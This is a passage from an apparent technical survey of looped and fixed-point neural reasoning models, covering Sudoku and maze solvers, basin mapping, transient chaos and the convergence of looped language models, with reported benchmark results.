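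Ren and Liu also looked for something like Hopfield's energy. They counted the surplus digits in every row, column and box, so that a row with two 4s adds one to the total and a legal grid scores zero. In their example, the wrong point was a shallow local minimum of this count, which rose slightly along the straight line to the solution before falling to zero. Updates to a Hopfield network provably never raise its energy, but nobody has shown that HRM's updates lower the number of conflicts. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that HRM minimises this count.

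### Raising accuracy with more attempts

If HRM fails because it gets stuck, a different path might succeed. Ren and Liu first tried disturbing the state in random directions, but this usually disrupted the computation. They then varied the puzzle instead, relabelling its digits (for example, swapping all the 3s and 7s) and reversing the change in the answer. They also varied the weights by using ten versions of the model saved during the second half of training. They discarded the runs in which HRM's learned stop signal never triggered and took the majority answer from the rest.

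| Attempts on each puzzle | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Saved versions of the model | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The 96.9% comes from many runs per puzzle, so it isn't comparable with HRM's 55.0% from a single run. Better training alone added 4.9 points to the single-run score, but 11.5 points when both kinds of variation were used.

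On shortest-path mazes, the same methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, and the saved versions alone reached 92.1%. Wrong attractors were rarer than in Sudoku, and most failures came from runs that didn't stay at the solution.

### Guessing or reasoning

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses. In their view, it settles at the first fixed point it reaches, whether right or wrong, and more attempts help because each one is another guess.

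The relabelling experiment supports this best. The digits in a Sudoku are only labels, so a solver that applied the rules regardless of labels would solve either every relabelled version of a puzzle or none of them. Although its training included relabelled puzzles, HRM solves some versions and fails others, so its success depends partly on an arbitrary choice of labels. Voting over as few as nine relabelled versions added 18.2 points.

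The sudden drop in error is weaker evidence, because a person using only logic can also be stuck for a long time until one deduction lets them fill in the rest of the grid. Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate grids looked like a search that tries a possibility and backtracks at dead ends, which would also produce this kind of curve. The guesses also can't be close to random, since filling 50 blank cells at random would succeed less than once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

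Rodrigues and Kang conclude nearly the opposite, that HRM gradually refines a solution and takes the rules into account. Erasing its slow state lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points at the first step and by 26.0 at the last. Freezing the slow state near the start lowered the share by 9.1 points, but freezing it from the eighth step onwards lowered it very little. They could also read rule violations from the state with about 88% accuracy.

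These results don't settle the matter. The first two are averages over many puzzles, which would change smoothly even if each puzzle were solved in a sudden jump. Removing the directions that encoded rule violations did no more damage than removing random directions, so HRM may not use the information in that form. "Guessing" reasonably describes how a run ends up in one basin or another, but it doesn't explain why the correct grid is so often a resting state for a puzzle the model has never seen. That must depend on something HRM learned about Sudoku.

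### Training for better basins

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tried to train a solver whose correct answers have large, stable basins. They started from TRM, so they had to address the doubt about fixed points. They accept that the residual may never reach zero, but argue that a weaker form of convergence is enough, in which the state approaches a fixed point, stays in a stable region or keeps moving within a small set of states.

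This reply is convincing for puzzle solving, because the output layer picks the highest-scoring digit in each cell, so small movements of the state don't necessarily change the grid. But the reply doesn't justify HRM's training shortcut, whose formula requires an actual fixed point.

Huang and colleagues made two changes to training. Each run starts from a new random state, so the model can't rely on one familiar starting point, and gets penalised if some starts lead to wrong answers. Each step also includes a little noise:

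z → z + 0.95(f(z; x) − z) + 0.01ε

Here ε is a vector of normally distributed random numbers. The state moves 95% of the way to where f would take it and then receives a small random push. Random pushes mostly disrupted HRM, but this model learns to work with them.

The solver can use more computation at test time by either running more iterations, each equivalent to one of HRM's segments, or restarting from additional random states. After several restarts, Huang and colleagues choose the run with the lowest average residual over its last three iterations.

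| Model | Iterations × runs | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 64-layer network | single pass | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 16 × 1 | 55.0% | 0.3% |
| TRM | 16 × 1 | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 16 × 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 64 × 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 64 × 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The headline figure of 99.8% uses 8,192 iterations per puzzle, against 16 for TRM. With equal computation, the new training adds only 1.6 points on Sudoku. The gain is repeatable, since five training runs averaged 86.2% with the changes and 84.3% without them. The improvement on mazes is much larger, but Huang and colleagues deliberately used small models there because they found that larger ones were nearly perfect. They also used a new set of mazes, so HRM's 0.3% doesn't contradict its 74.5% on the original mazes.

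Ordinary networks fail on new Sudoku puzzles because they memorise the ones they were trained on. A 42-layer network solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but 2.6% of new ones. A network that looped two layers 21 times, also 42 layer applications, solved 32.6% of new puzzles.

The model trained with at most 16 iterations, but its accuracy kept improving when it ran for longer. On a sample of 2,048 test puzzles, accuracy rose from 84.3% at 16 iterations to 90.9% at 64, 94.6% at 256 and 96.1% at 1,024. The longest run is equivalent to a pass through about 43,000 layers. Exceeding 99% on the full test set required restarts as well as extra iterations. A learned stopping signal cut the average number of iterations from 1,024 to 59 and reduced accuracy only to 95.3%, so most puzzles finish early and a few need very long runs.

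Changing how the state updates can also improve a solver, as random starts and noise do. In STRM, a model from Glass and colleagues, each step averages the old state with a new one, and different parts of the state change at different speeds. STRM solved 91.2% of puzzles in a single run of 16 segments, compared with 86.4% for the Equilibrium Reasoner. Without the averaging, STRM's accuracy fell to 55.0%.

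Averaging leaves fixed points where they are, because if f(z) equals z, any average of z and f(z) is also z. But it can make an unstable fixed point stable. Suppose the slope of f at a fixed point is −1.5, so a disturbance changes sign and grows by half at every step. If each new state is an equal mixture of the old state and f's output, the slope becomes 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. Better stability could account for some of STRM's advantage. Glass and colleagues attribute the advantage to less overfitting, which is consistent with the version without averaging solving over 99% of its training puzzles. They didn't test which effect matters more.

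### Four landscapes and their remedies

Huang and colleagues mapped where runs end up by starting them from 512 random states on a sample of 256 puzzles. They describe four landscapes (arrangements of attractors and basins), each of which needs a different remedy.

| Landscape for a given puzzle | What helps |
|---|---|
| No attractor gives the right answer | Different training; more computation is no use |
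| Right and wrong attractors coexist | More restarts |
| The right attractor has a small or weak basin | More restarts, plus more iterations for runs that settle slowly |
| The right attractor has a large, stable basin | More iterations |

If the right basin contains 5% of the possible starting states, a single run will usually miss it, but the chance that 128 independent restarts all miss it is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.14%. Each run still needs time to settle, and Huang and colleagues found that restarts helped little when runs had fewer than about four iterations. More iterations don't help a run already in a wrong basin, unless noise pushes it out.

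The landscape depends on the training data too. In the original maze set, most mazes have several shortest paths, but only one counts as correct. Models trained on these mazes didn't improve with more iterations. Huang and colleagues blame the arbitrary choice of path, so they built mazes with a single shortest path.

Glass and colleagues found a more specific fault in TRM's version of the data. The original paths followed a consistent rule for choosing among equally short routes, but TRM was also trained on rotated and reflected mazes whose paths broke that rule. After they recomputed those paths, TRM reached 94.5% at its best checkpoint, up from the published 85.3%. A solver can evidently learn to prefer one of several valid paths if the paths in its training data are chosen consistently.

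*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a Sudoku solver whose attractors change with a single setting, which controls how strongly the puzzle influences each step. At the trained value of 0.47, the state reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. At 0.1, the state didn't converge. Above 0.7, it converged within a few steps to the same fixed point from every start, but that point no longer solved the puzzle.

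### What a low residual shows

In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, lower residuals went with fewer errors, which is why they use the residual to choose between runs. Their paper also sets out what a low residual can establish. Suppose that, within a basin, each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most L times what it was, where L is below 1. The distance from the state to the fixed point is then at most

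residual / (1 − L)

If the residual is 0.01 and L is 0.5, the fixed point is at most 0.02 away. If L is 0.99, it could be as far away as 1. A small residual is therefore much weaker evidence that the fixed point is close when convergence is slow. This matters for solvers that stop once their state barely changes. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes a puzzle on which the solver from Movahedi and colleagues stopped at a state that wasn't a fixed point.

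Even an exact fixed point may be wrong. A low residual guarantees a correct grid only if the nearby fixed point decodes to the right answer, and by a large enough margin that the remaining distance doesn't matter. The residual measures neither the correctness nor the margin. In TRM without the new training, choosing the run with the lowest residual could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs had converged to wrong attractors. When training included random starts and noise, choosing by residual did as well as the vote or better. The connection between convergence and correctness therefore depends on what a particular model has learned, and needs checking for each new model and task.

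If only 5% of runs find the right answer and most of the others agree on the same wrong one, voting will fail, but choosing by residual can still succeed if the correct fixed point has the strongest convergence. Another option is to train a score for choosing among runs. Glass and colleagues cite a version of TRM that reaches 98.75% by running noisy attempts in parallel and choosing among them with its stopping signal, which is trained to predict whether the current answer is correct.

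For Sudoku, checking the rules is an easier way to choose among restarts than comparing residuals. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, the solver settled on stable but wrong grids for a few puzzles, and the paper suggests choosing among restarts by how many rules each grid breaks. A program can check the rules and the original clues almost instantly, and no wrong grid will pass, however stable it is. Selecting by residual would be more useful for problems whose answers are hard to check, but Huang and colleagues' main tests used Sudoku and mazes, where checking is easy.

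## Why small changes alter the time a looped solver needs

Some HRM runs stay near a wrong grid for many segments and then jump to the solution. Lai, Bao and colleagues found in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) that the length of this delay can depend on tiny differences in the starting state. On hard problems, two runs that start in almost the same state may need very different numbers of loops to reach the same answer.

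### Mapping the time to an answer

Lai and colleagues keep the puzzle and the weights fixed and vary only the starting state. The state contains far too many numbers to map in full, so they pick a random point z₀ and two random directions u and v at right angles to each other, and start the solver from

z₀ + au + bv

for a grid of values of a and b, typically 200 by 200. Each of these 40,000 starts gets a colour that shows how many loops pass before the decoded answer stops changing.

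The researchers used a different solver for each of four tasks. The Equilibrium Reasoner solved Sudoku, and the fixed-point model from Movahedi and colleagues solved mazes. TRM worked on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters, worked on Countdown, in which the solver has to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers switched off the noise that the Equilibrium Reasoner normally adds, so its convergence time depended only on where it started. They got similar results when they repeated the maze and Countdown tests with other solvers.

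On hard problems the maps look like fractals, with new detail appearing as one zooms in. Each coloured region is a set of starting points that need the same number of loops. Lai and colleagues call these regions "basins", but neighbouring regions usually lead to the same answer, so nearly the whole map can lie inside one basin of attraction.

Their selection of maps partly guarantees this, because for the statistics they dropped every map on which fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final answer. The statistics therefore can't measure how often a solver reaches the same answer from different starts, only how much the timing varies when it does. Fractal boundaries can also separate different answers. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012), in *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction*, found such boundaries between groups of solutions once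 a problem had enough constraints.

### How intricate the maps are

To measure how finely the colours are mixed, Lai and colleagues use basin entropy, which Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues introduced in *Basin entropy* (2016). The map is a grid of small boxes, and each box gets the score

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of points in the box that have colour i. If every point in a box needs 6 loops, the box scores zero. If half need 6 and half need 14, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Basin entropy is the average over all boxes.

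Lai and colleagues had at least 300 usable maps for each pairing of solver and task. Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops, which they treat as a measure of difficulty. Part of this rise is to be expected, because solving times can't vary much when a puzzle takes only three loops on average. High entropy alone also doesn't prove that a map is fractal. In a test by Daza and colleagues, an average entropy above ln 2 along the boundaries is enough to show this, but their colours stand for different final states rather than numbers of loops. Smooth boundaries between final states rarely bring more than two colours into one box, whereas a smooth rise from 5 to 15 loops can easily do so.

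Magnifying a solver's map of loop counts gives better evidence. If two starting points are a distance ε apart, the chance that they need different numbers of loops shrinks roughly as ε^α. For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving the distance halves the chance. If α were 0.2, the distance would have to shrink 32-fold to halve the chance. Some solvers' maps stayed about equally complex at every magnification that Lai and colleagues tried. Others were "slim fractals", which become simpler at higher magnification.

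In slim fractals, a small enough change in the starting state makes no difference, so Lai and colleagues' claim that even an infinitesimal change can lengthen convergence by orders of magnitude is too strong. The claim also can't hold for the Equilibrium Reasoner as they ran it, because it could loop at most 24 times.

### Delays near almost correct answers

A pendulum with friction can take very different amounts of time to reach the same resting position. It has an attractor, where it hangs straight down, and a saddle point, where it balances upright. Suppose that near the saddle point, its tilt from upright doubles every tenth of a second. A pendulum that starts a thousand times closer to upright then takes about one second longer to fall, but it still ends up hanging down.

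The delay follows a simple pattern when there is one saddle point, but when there are many, two neighbouring trajectories can separate at the first saddle, meet different saddles afterwards and reach the attractor at very different times. Lai and colleagues compare this to Plinko, a game in which a disc bounces down through rows of pegs. This is transient chaos, in which small differences grow for a while, as in a chaotic process, but disappear once all trajectories reach the attractor.

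Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012), in *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, had already seen transient chaos in a hand-designed solver built from differential equations. They mapped the solver's starting points, colouring each by the digit the solver currently favoured in one cell. On an easy puzzle with 34 clues, the map had only two colours and soon settled almost entirely on the one for the correct digit. On Platinum Blonde, a notoriously hard puzzle with 21 clues, the map broke up into a fractal of several colours before settling on one. The share of starts still unsolved at time t falls roughly as e^(−κt), so a smaller κ means longer delays. Their hardness scale, −log₁₀ κ, agreed well with human difficulty ratings, and each extra point means delays about ten times as long.

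In the trained solvers, the saddle points seem to be nearly correct answers. Lai and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the two directions in which the states varied most. Fast runs went straight to the solution, while slow ones made detours and lingered. When they decoded the states where runs lingered, they found Sudoku grids with repeated digits and maze paths that led into dead ends.

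One proposed explanation for the change in solving time is that adding a constraint to a puzzle can turn an old solution into a saddle point, which attracts the solver's state for a while but can no longer hold it. If a maze has two routes to the exit and someone builds a wall across one, the blocked route stops being a solution, but a solver may still follow it to the wall before turning back.

For the large solvers this evidence is indirect, because a state could also move slowly with no fixed point nearby. Lai and colleagues looked for further signs of saddles with the fast Lyapunov indicator. *On the predictability of Galileo disposal orbits* (2019), a study of satellite paths, defines this indicator as the largest stretching of a small disturbance anywhere along a trajectory. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent is an average, so it may not reveal a large separation between nearby trajectories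 that later closes.

After each loop, Lai and colleagues compared the decoded answer from each start with those of its neighbours on the grid and kept the largest difference. High values form lines on the map where neighbouring starts take different routes. Across puzzles, this difference rose strongly with how often a run switched between candidate answers. That fits the idea that runs pass from one failed attempt to the next, but the two measures overlap, because both come from decoded answers and neighbouring runs that keep changing their answers have more chances to differ.

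### Watching wrong answers lose their stability

The clearest evidence comes from a small looped transformer that Lai and colleagues trained themselves. It solves eight linear equations in eight unknowns modulo 3, which means that only remainders after division by 3 count. For example, if x + y = 0 and x + 2y = 1, subtracting the first equation from the second gives y = 1, so x must be 2, because 2 + 1 leaves a remainder of 0. Each unknown can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, candidate answers.

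Before about 150,000 training steps, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers. A run settled smoothly at a nearby one, and the maps of convergence time were not fractal. Around step 150,000, the wrong answers became unstable saddle points, and runs began to reach the true solution. The share of correct answers and the basin entropy both rose abruptly.

The researchers checked the change in stability directly by calculating how small disturbances to the hidden state grow or shrink. Until the same point in training, disturbances shrank in every direction. After it, they grew at first in some directions, but only for unknowns that require combining several equations, as in the example above, and not for those the model could find by simple substitution.

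In this model, accuracy and sensitivity have the same source. Early in training, the process is predictable because it stops at the nearest answer. It can solve the harder equations only once it can leave wrong answers, and leaving them makes its route depend on small details of where it started.

### How much depends on the solver

Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably make reasoning slow. Other work on looped models suggests that speed also depends a good deal on the solver.

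Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained very small networks to decide whether a number was positive or negative. Ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights all reached perfect accuracy, but they settled in different ways. In five of them, making the number larger brought the fixed point for the wrong decision together with a saddle point, and both vanished. Just beyond that threshold, the state moves slowly through the region where the two points were. The delay is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the distance from the threshold, so a problem four times closer to the threshold takes twice as long.

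In networks of this type, doubling the loop limit cuts the share of unfinished problems to about a quarter. Kim confirmed this on 84,000 problems. In another of the ten networks, the wrong fixed point remained but became unstable as the state began to circle around it, and the rule didn't apply. Networks trained on the same task can therefore show different patterns of delay, depending on how training turns out.

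A run can also be slow after it has found the answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied how HRM and the fixed-point model from Movahedi and colleagues behave near correct solutions. In both models, the hidden state oscillates around the fixed point, and the oscillation shrinks slowly. If it shrinks by 5% per step, it takes about 90 steps to become a hundred times smaller. When they removed the oscillating part of the fixed-point model's state once and let the run continue, the model settled sooner and gave the same answer. Suppressing the oscillation earlier in the run lowered accuracy, so some of that motion seems to help the model find the solution.

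Classical systems have both kinds of delay. Cantisán et al. (2020), in *Transient dynamics of the Lorenz system with a parameter drift*, trace some long delays in a simple model of convection to transient chaos and others to slowly fading oscillations. The maps from Lai and colleagues largely exclude delays from fading oscillations, because they record only the time until the decoded answer stops changing. Both kinds delay a solver that runs until its hidden state stops changing.

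Park and Rusch also built a solver that ignores a certain kind of rotation in the hidden state when it decides whether to stop. Its median time per Sudoku was 1.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 for the fixed-point model, and the slowest 5% of puzzles took at least 60 seconds, compared with 168. The new solver was nearly three times as fast by both measures, but in both solvers the slowest 5% took at least 31 times the median. This gives some support to the view that hard problems cause delays in any solver.

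### Stable answers and unstable paths

An attractor guarantees that nearby states end up in the same place, but not that they take the same route. In a disturbance test on the fractal maps, slightly changing the starting state would usually leave the solver's final grid the same but often change its path. The run may pass through different wrong grids and take much longer. Treating the intermediate grids as the solver's reasoning would therefore give a different account for each starting state.

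Consistency depends on the number of loops allowed as well as on the attractor, because two runs that start in the same basin can need different numbers of loops. If one run needs 12 loops, its neighbour needs 20, and the solver stops after 16, the first run gives the solution and the second may give a grid with a repeated digit.

Lai and colleagues tested only looped models, though they present their results as an explanation of slow reasoning in general. Written chains of thought differ because their growing context never returns to an earlier state, as Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Two chains that reach the same answer by different routes are in different states, and the difference can affect whatever the model writes next. A growing context also can't have a saddle point in the strict sense, because adding a token always changes the state.

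Jaca and colleagues showed that small disturbances change written reasoning, but they measured only when two texts separate. Transient chaos would also require the texts to come back together, at least in their answers. No one has measured how fast an early error grows over a chain of reasoning, which Farid lists as an open problem.

The closest parallel to lingering near a saddle point may be a model that keeps repeating itself. Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on school mathematics problems. Below the recommended temperature of 0.6, it repeated the same step until its token budget ran out. But a looped solver leaves a saddle because a small displacement grows, while a sampled chain has to draw a different token to stop repeating. At low temperatures, the chance of drawing one is roughly e^(−Δ/T) per token, where Δ is the gap in score between the repeated token and the next-highest-scoring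 token. With a gap of 5, the chance is about 0.7% at temperature 1 and 0.005% at temperature 0.5.

Researchers could test the parallel by running a model on many slightly altered versions of a prompt and recording how many tokens pass before each chain's answer stops changing. If the mechanism carries over, most chains should agree on the answer but differ widely in length, and the extra tokens in the long ones should consist of nearly correct attempts.

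## Whether looped language models settle on ordinary text

Most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, unlike a Sudoku, which has one right answer. After "She poured herself a cup of", for example, "tea" and "coffee" both make sense. So if a looped language model settles on ordinary text, it settles in a state that gives each possible next token a fixed probability, not in one that stands for a single correct word.

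### Which models reach a fixed point

Most looped language models have three parts. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, first turn the text into a set of vectors e. A block of layers then repeats the update

h → R(h, e)

where the state h contains one vector per token and usually starts as random noise. Finally, another few layers, the coda, turn the last state into next-token probabilities. Using e again in every loop, as a Sudoku solver does with its puzzle, is known as input injection. The model goes through all its loops before it draws a token, then does so again for the next one. The question here is whether the loop converges, not whether the growing text does.

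In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 maths word problems with written solutions. They measured how far each state was from the state after the last loop.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection | Reaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | yes, for nearly all tokens |
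| Llama 3.2 1B, converted to a looped model | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | no |

The first three models settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's steps shrank, but shrinking steps can still add up to a large distance. If the first step has length 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, all in the same direction, the total distance grows without limit, even though the hundredth step covers only 0.01. Comparing each state with a much later one reveals such drift, which the residual alone can miss.

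In Huginn, about 0.02% of the tokens in a set of maths questions circled or drifted instead of settling. The share was 0.14% when a long description of Huginn's persona came before each question. A token counted as settled if its vector pointed within about 18 degrees of its final direction in at least 90% of the loops, so a token moving in a small orbit could still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose these thresholds by eye and warn against relying on the exact percentages.

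### A resting state for each layer

A loop can reach a fixed point even though its state changes from layer to layer. Suppose a loop has two layers, the first of which adds 3 to a number and the second of which halves the result. Starting from 0, the first layer's output is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. The second layer's output is 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and approaches 3. The loop as a whole has a fixed point at 3, but someone who checks the state after every layer will see it keep alternating between 6 and 3.

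Blayney and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of layers. If a full loop leaves the state unchanged, the state after each layer is also the same in every loop. Attention must then stop changing too, because each layer has the same weights and now receives the same input. While the state is still settling, the change in a layer's attention pattern from one loop to the next is at most

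(Bκ / √d) × the change in the layer's input

where B limits the size of the inputs, κ is the size of the matrix that compares queries with keys, and d is the length of a query vector.

However, steady attention doesn't prove that the state has settled. Ouro's attention patterns changed little from loop to loop for the first eight loops, but changed markedly later.

Once a loop has settled, it repeats the same computation. In the converted Llama, each pass through the loop spread attention across the text much as the corresponding layers of an ordinary Llama do. The researchers found similar attention behaviour on passages about everyday situations, so it isn't limited to maths. Further loops repeat the same stages of reasoning without adding new ones, and Blayney and colleagues leave open whether this helps or limits the model.

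### Keeping the loop stable

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explain much of the difference between stable and unstable loops with a simplified update. They separate the part that carries the old state forward from the part that adds the input, and leave out attention and the feed-forward blocks. With single numbers instead of vectors, this gives

h → ah + be

If the term be is 1, the state settles at 2 when a is 0.5, but grows by 1 in every loop when a is 1. In the full model, a is a matrix, and the corresponding condition for settling is that its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1.

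Parcae builds this condition into the model with a matrix that multiplies each number in the state by its own learned factor, which always lies between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while a looped model without the constraint did so only at the lowest. In the runs that failed, the spectral radius had reached 1 or more.

The condition doesn't guarantee convergence, because attention and the feed-forward blocks can still push states apart. For example, the rule x → tanh(2x) carries none of the old state forward directly, so a = 0, but its fixed point at zero is unstable.

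Blayney and colleagues tested this factor by training versions of a small Parcae model that differed only in the factor's value. They trained the models with an average of about 8 loops and a maximum of 16, then ran them for up to 128. With a factor of 0.25, the model predicted text equally well however long it ran. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training range. This is good evidence that the factor itself affects whether extra loops make predictions worse.

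Extra loops can bring little improvement even when a model is stable. In a 140-million-parameter model with Parcae's changes, the prediction error fell from 3.28 after one loop to 2.97 after four, but only to 2.95 after eight.

A more direct method is to penalise instability in the whole update, including attention. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, estimate how strongly a full loop can amplify small disturbances and train the model to keep this amplification below a limit. On grade-school maths, Ouro's accuracy after eight loops was 20.47% below its peak. With the new training, the drop was 8.26% and the peak was 4.01% higher.

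Yang and colleagues also found that a stable state can give a wrong answer. They trained single-layer models with four loops to add four-digit numbers. When models that rescaled the whole state after each update ran for more loops, the state stayed within bounds and approached an attractor, but accuracy fell. These are spurious attractors, like the wrong grids in which Sudoku solvers can settle.

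### Tokens that settle out of order

Some tokens in a text can settle while others do not, because each token has its own vector. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured each token's residual relative to the size of its vector. They counted a token as converged from the first loop after which this residual stayed below 2% in every loop they measured.

In Huginn, tokens converged after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and its convergence time was only 0.14. A later token can converge first, even though it depends on earlier ones, because it may attend little to those still changing and because the 2% threshold allows some remaining change.

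Whether a model settles also depends on how it was trained, so looping the layers isn't enough to create a fixed point. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained models of Huginn's design with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. When the training gradient covered all five loops, the extra loops raised perplexity by more than 25%. When it covered only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%. *Solve the Loop* points out that a model trained on a fixed number of loops can learn a procedure that reaches a good state at the last loop but would leave it at the next.

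A second experiment comes closer to a disturbance test. At each loop, a token normally reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced at that same loop. The researchers kept only the keys and values from the final loop, so each new token read those at every loop. This changes the token's path, but if the loop has an attractor, the token should still end up in nearly the same state. Perplexity rose by at most 3% in the model trained with gradients through two loops, compared with 21% in the model trained with gradients through all five. In a larger model trained with a fixed number of loops, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 50.6% to 21.2%.

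### Defining the output as a fixed point

An Attractor Model, the design that *Solve the Loop* introduced, makes the fixed point part of the model's definition. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, reads the text and proposes an output y₀. A smaller network g then looks for a state y* that satisfies

y* = g(y*, y₀)

and the model converts y* into next-token probabilities. To find y* faster than plain looping would, the solver combines several recent states to estimate where the sequence is heading. It stops when the residual falls below about 0.03% of the size of the state, or when it reaches a step limit.

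The model has to add the proposal y₀ at every step. In a small test model, 99.7% of tokens converged when y₀ was added at each step, compared with 12.4% when it was used only as the starting point. If y₀ is only the starting point, g is the same function for every text, so if all starting points led to one attractor, the model would make the same prediction regardless of the text.

The Attractor Models predicted text better than the ordinary transformers and Parcae models with the same number of parameters. The table gives their perplexities, where lower is better, with the number of layers in brackets.

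| Parameters | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 (6) | 19.06 (6) | 18.30 (8) |
| 370 million | 15.79 (12) | 14.49 (12) | 14.03 (17) |
| 770 million | 13.08 (18) | 12.49 (18) | 12.09 (37) |

The largest Attractor Model also scored 26.83 on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on twice as much text, scored 25.45, though its perplexity was slightly lower, at 11.95.

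The fixed point may not account for all of this advantage. The largest Attractor Model has the same width as the models it is compared with but about twice as many layers. The two smaller ones are both deeper and wider than the models they are compared with. The total parameter counts match, but the designs distribute the parameters differently, and a deeper backbone might predict better even without a solver.

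After training, the solver adds little to the backbone's proposal. The Attractor Models performed best after one solver step, but the proposal alone was about as good. At 140 million parameters, the proposal matched or beat Parcae with eight loops. During training, the number of solver steps soon fell to the minimum allowed. *Solve the Loop* calls this equilibrium internalization. The training signal passes through the fixed point into the backbone, which learns to propose something close to the solver's final result.

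The evidence that the backbone starts near the fixed point is strong. It is less clear whether learning to do so makes the backbone good, since the largest model's backbone has 35 layers of its own, which could also explain its quality. Training the same backbone without the solver would help to answer this. In either case, the finished model does very little settling when it answers. Most of the computation happens in one ordinary pass, and the fixed point matters mainly during training.

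*Solve the Loop* also argues that this kind of training keeps the loop stable. The exact gradient contains the factor 1/(1 − J) from the formula behind HRM's training. This factor grows without limit as the slope J approaches 1, which should stop training from making the loop unstable. But the two smaller language models used HRM's shortcut, which leaves the factor out. The factor also does not prevent instability near J = −1, where it is only about 0.5. Below −1, the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other and lands farther away at every step.

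### Oscillating states that already hold the answer

Movahedi and colleagues found such oscillations in their Fixed-Point Reasoners, which loop until the residual is below 10%. To keep the state bounded, these models shrink the old state before mixing the input back in. If they shrink it enough, the loop must converge to a single fixed point, but how much they shrink it is learned and may not be enough. The solver therefore takes smaller steps whenever the residual stops improving, to damp any oscillation. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, without damping, between 37% and 100% of examples never met the stopping criterion.

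The method adapts well to harder problems. In one task, the model had to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. After training on series of 32 rearrangements, it was 98.8% accurate on series of 128, and it used more loops for longer series. Movahedi and colleagues tested the method only on puzzles and similar tasks, not on natural language.

The model's answers are often right even though its states have not settled. *Reasoning on the Simplex* tested the model on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 89% of them. None of its final states had a residual below 0.1%, and the median residual was 3.1%.

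Park and Rusch explain how a single oscillation can keep the rest of the state moving. Suppose one part of the state follows u → −0.95u, so it changes sign and shrinks by 5% at each step, and another follows v → 0.5v + u, with both starting at 1. Without u, v would halve at every step and be about a millionth of its original size after 20 steps. Because u is added at each step, v is still about a quarter of its original size. If u didn't shrink, v would never settle.

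This explains why the fixed-point model settled sooner but gave the same answer after Park and Rusch removed its oscillation. They used the slopes at the fixed point to predict how much time this would save, and the runs closely matched their predictions. A state can therefore hold the right answer well before it stops moving.

Those experiments used puzzle solvers. The closest evidence for language comes from the question on which Blayney and colleagues found Huginn's largest orbit. The model's attention statistics stayed broadly steady from loop to loop even though its state kept circling. This suggests that the orbit did little harm, although steady attention doesn't guarantee steady next-token probabilities.

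### What convergence makes consistent

Once a looped model has converged, extra loops no longer change its next-token probabilities. The most likely token can stop changing before then. *Reasoning on the Simplex* gives a condition for this, using a model whose state is a set of probabilities. If no probability changes by more than 0.01 in a step, a token that leads by more than 0.02 before the step still leads after it. If two tokens are almost tied, a small change can swap their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

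Convergence can also make a model insensitive to its random starting state, but only if all the likely starting states lie in the same basin. Following one run for 128 loops can't show that they do. The experiment with final keys and values gives some indirect support, because tokens that took a different path usually ended with similar predictions.

Repeated samples can still differ, because a loop may settle completely on probabilities of 60% for "tea" and 40% for "coffee". *Reasoning on the Simplex* also trained a language model, and its method for generating text has to allow for this. If the model keeps looping until one token is a clear favourite, it may never choose one, because the probabilities may already have settled without producing one.

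Convergence also does not ensure that a model gives the same answer to a reworded question. Each wording has its own fixed point, just as each Sudoku puzzle does. Two wordings will produce the same answer only if the model has learned to give them fixed points that favour the same tokens.

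## Prompts that converge across the layers of an ordinary transformer

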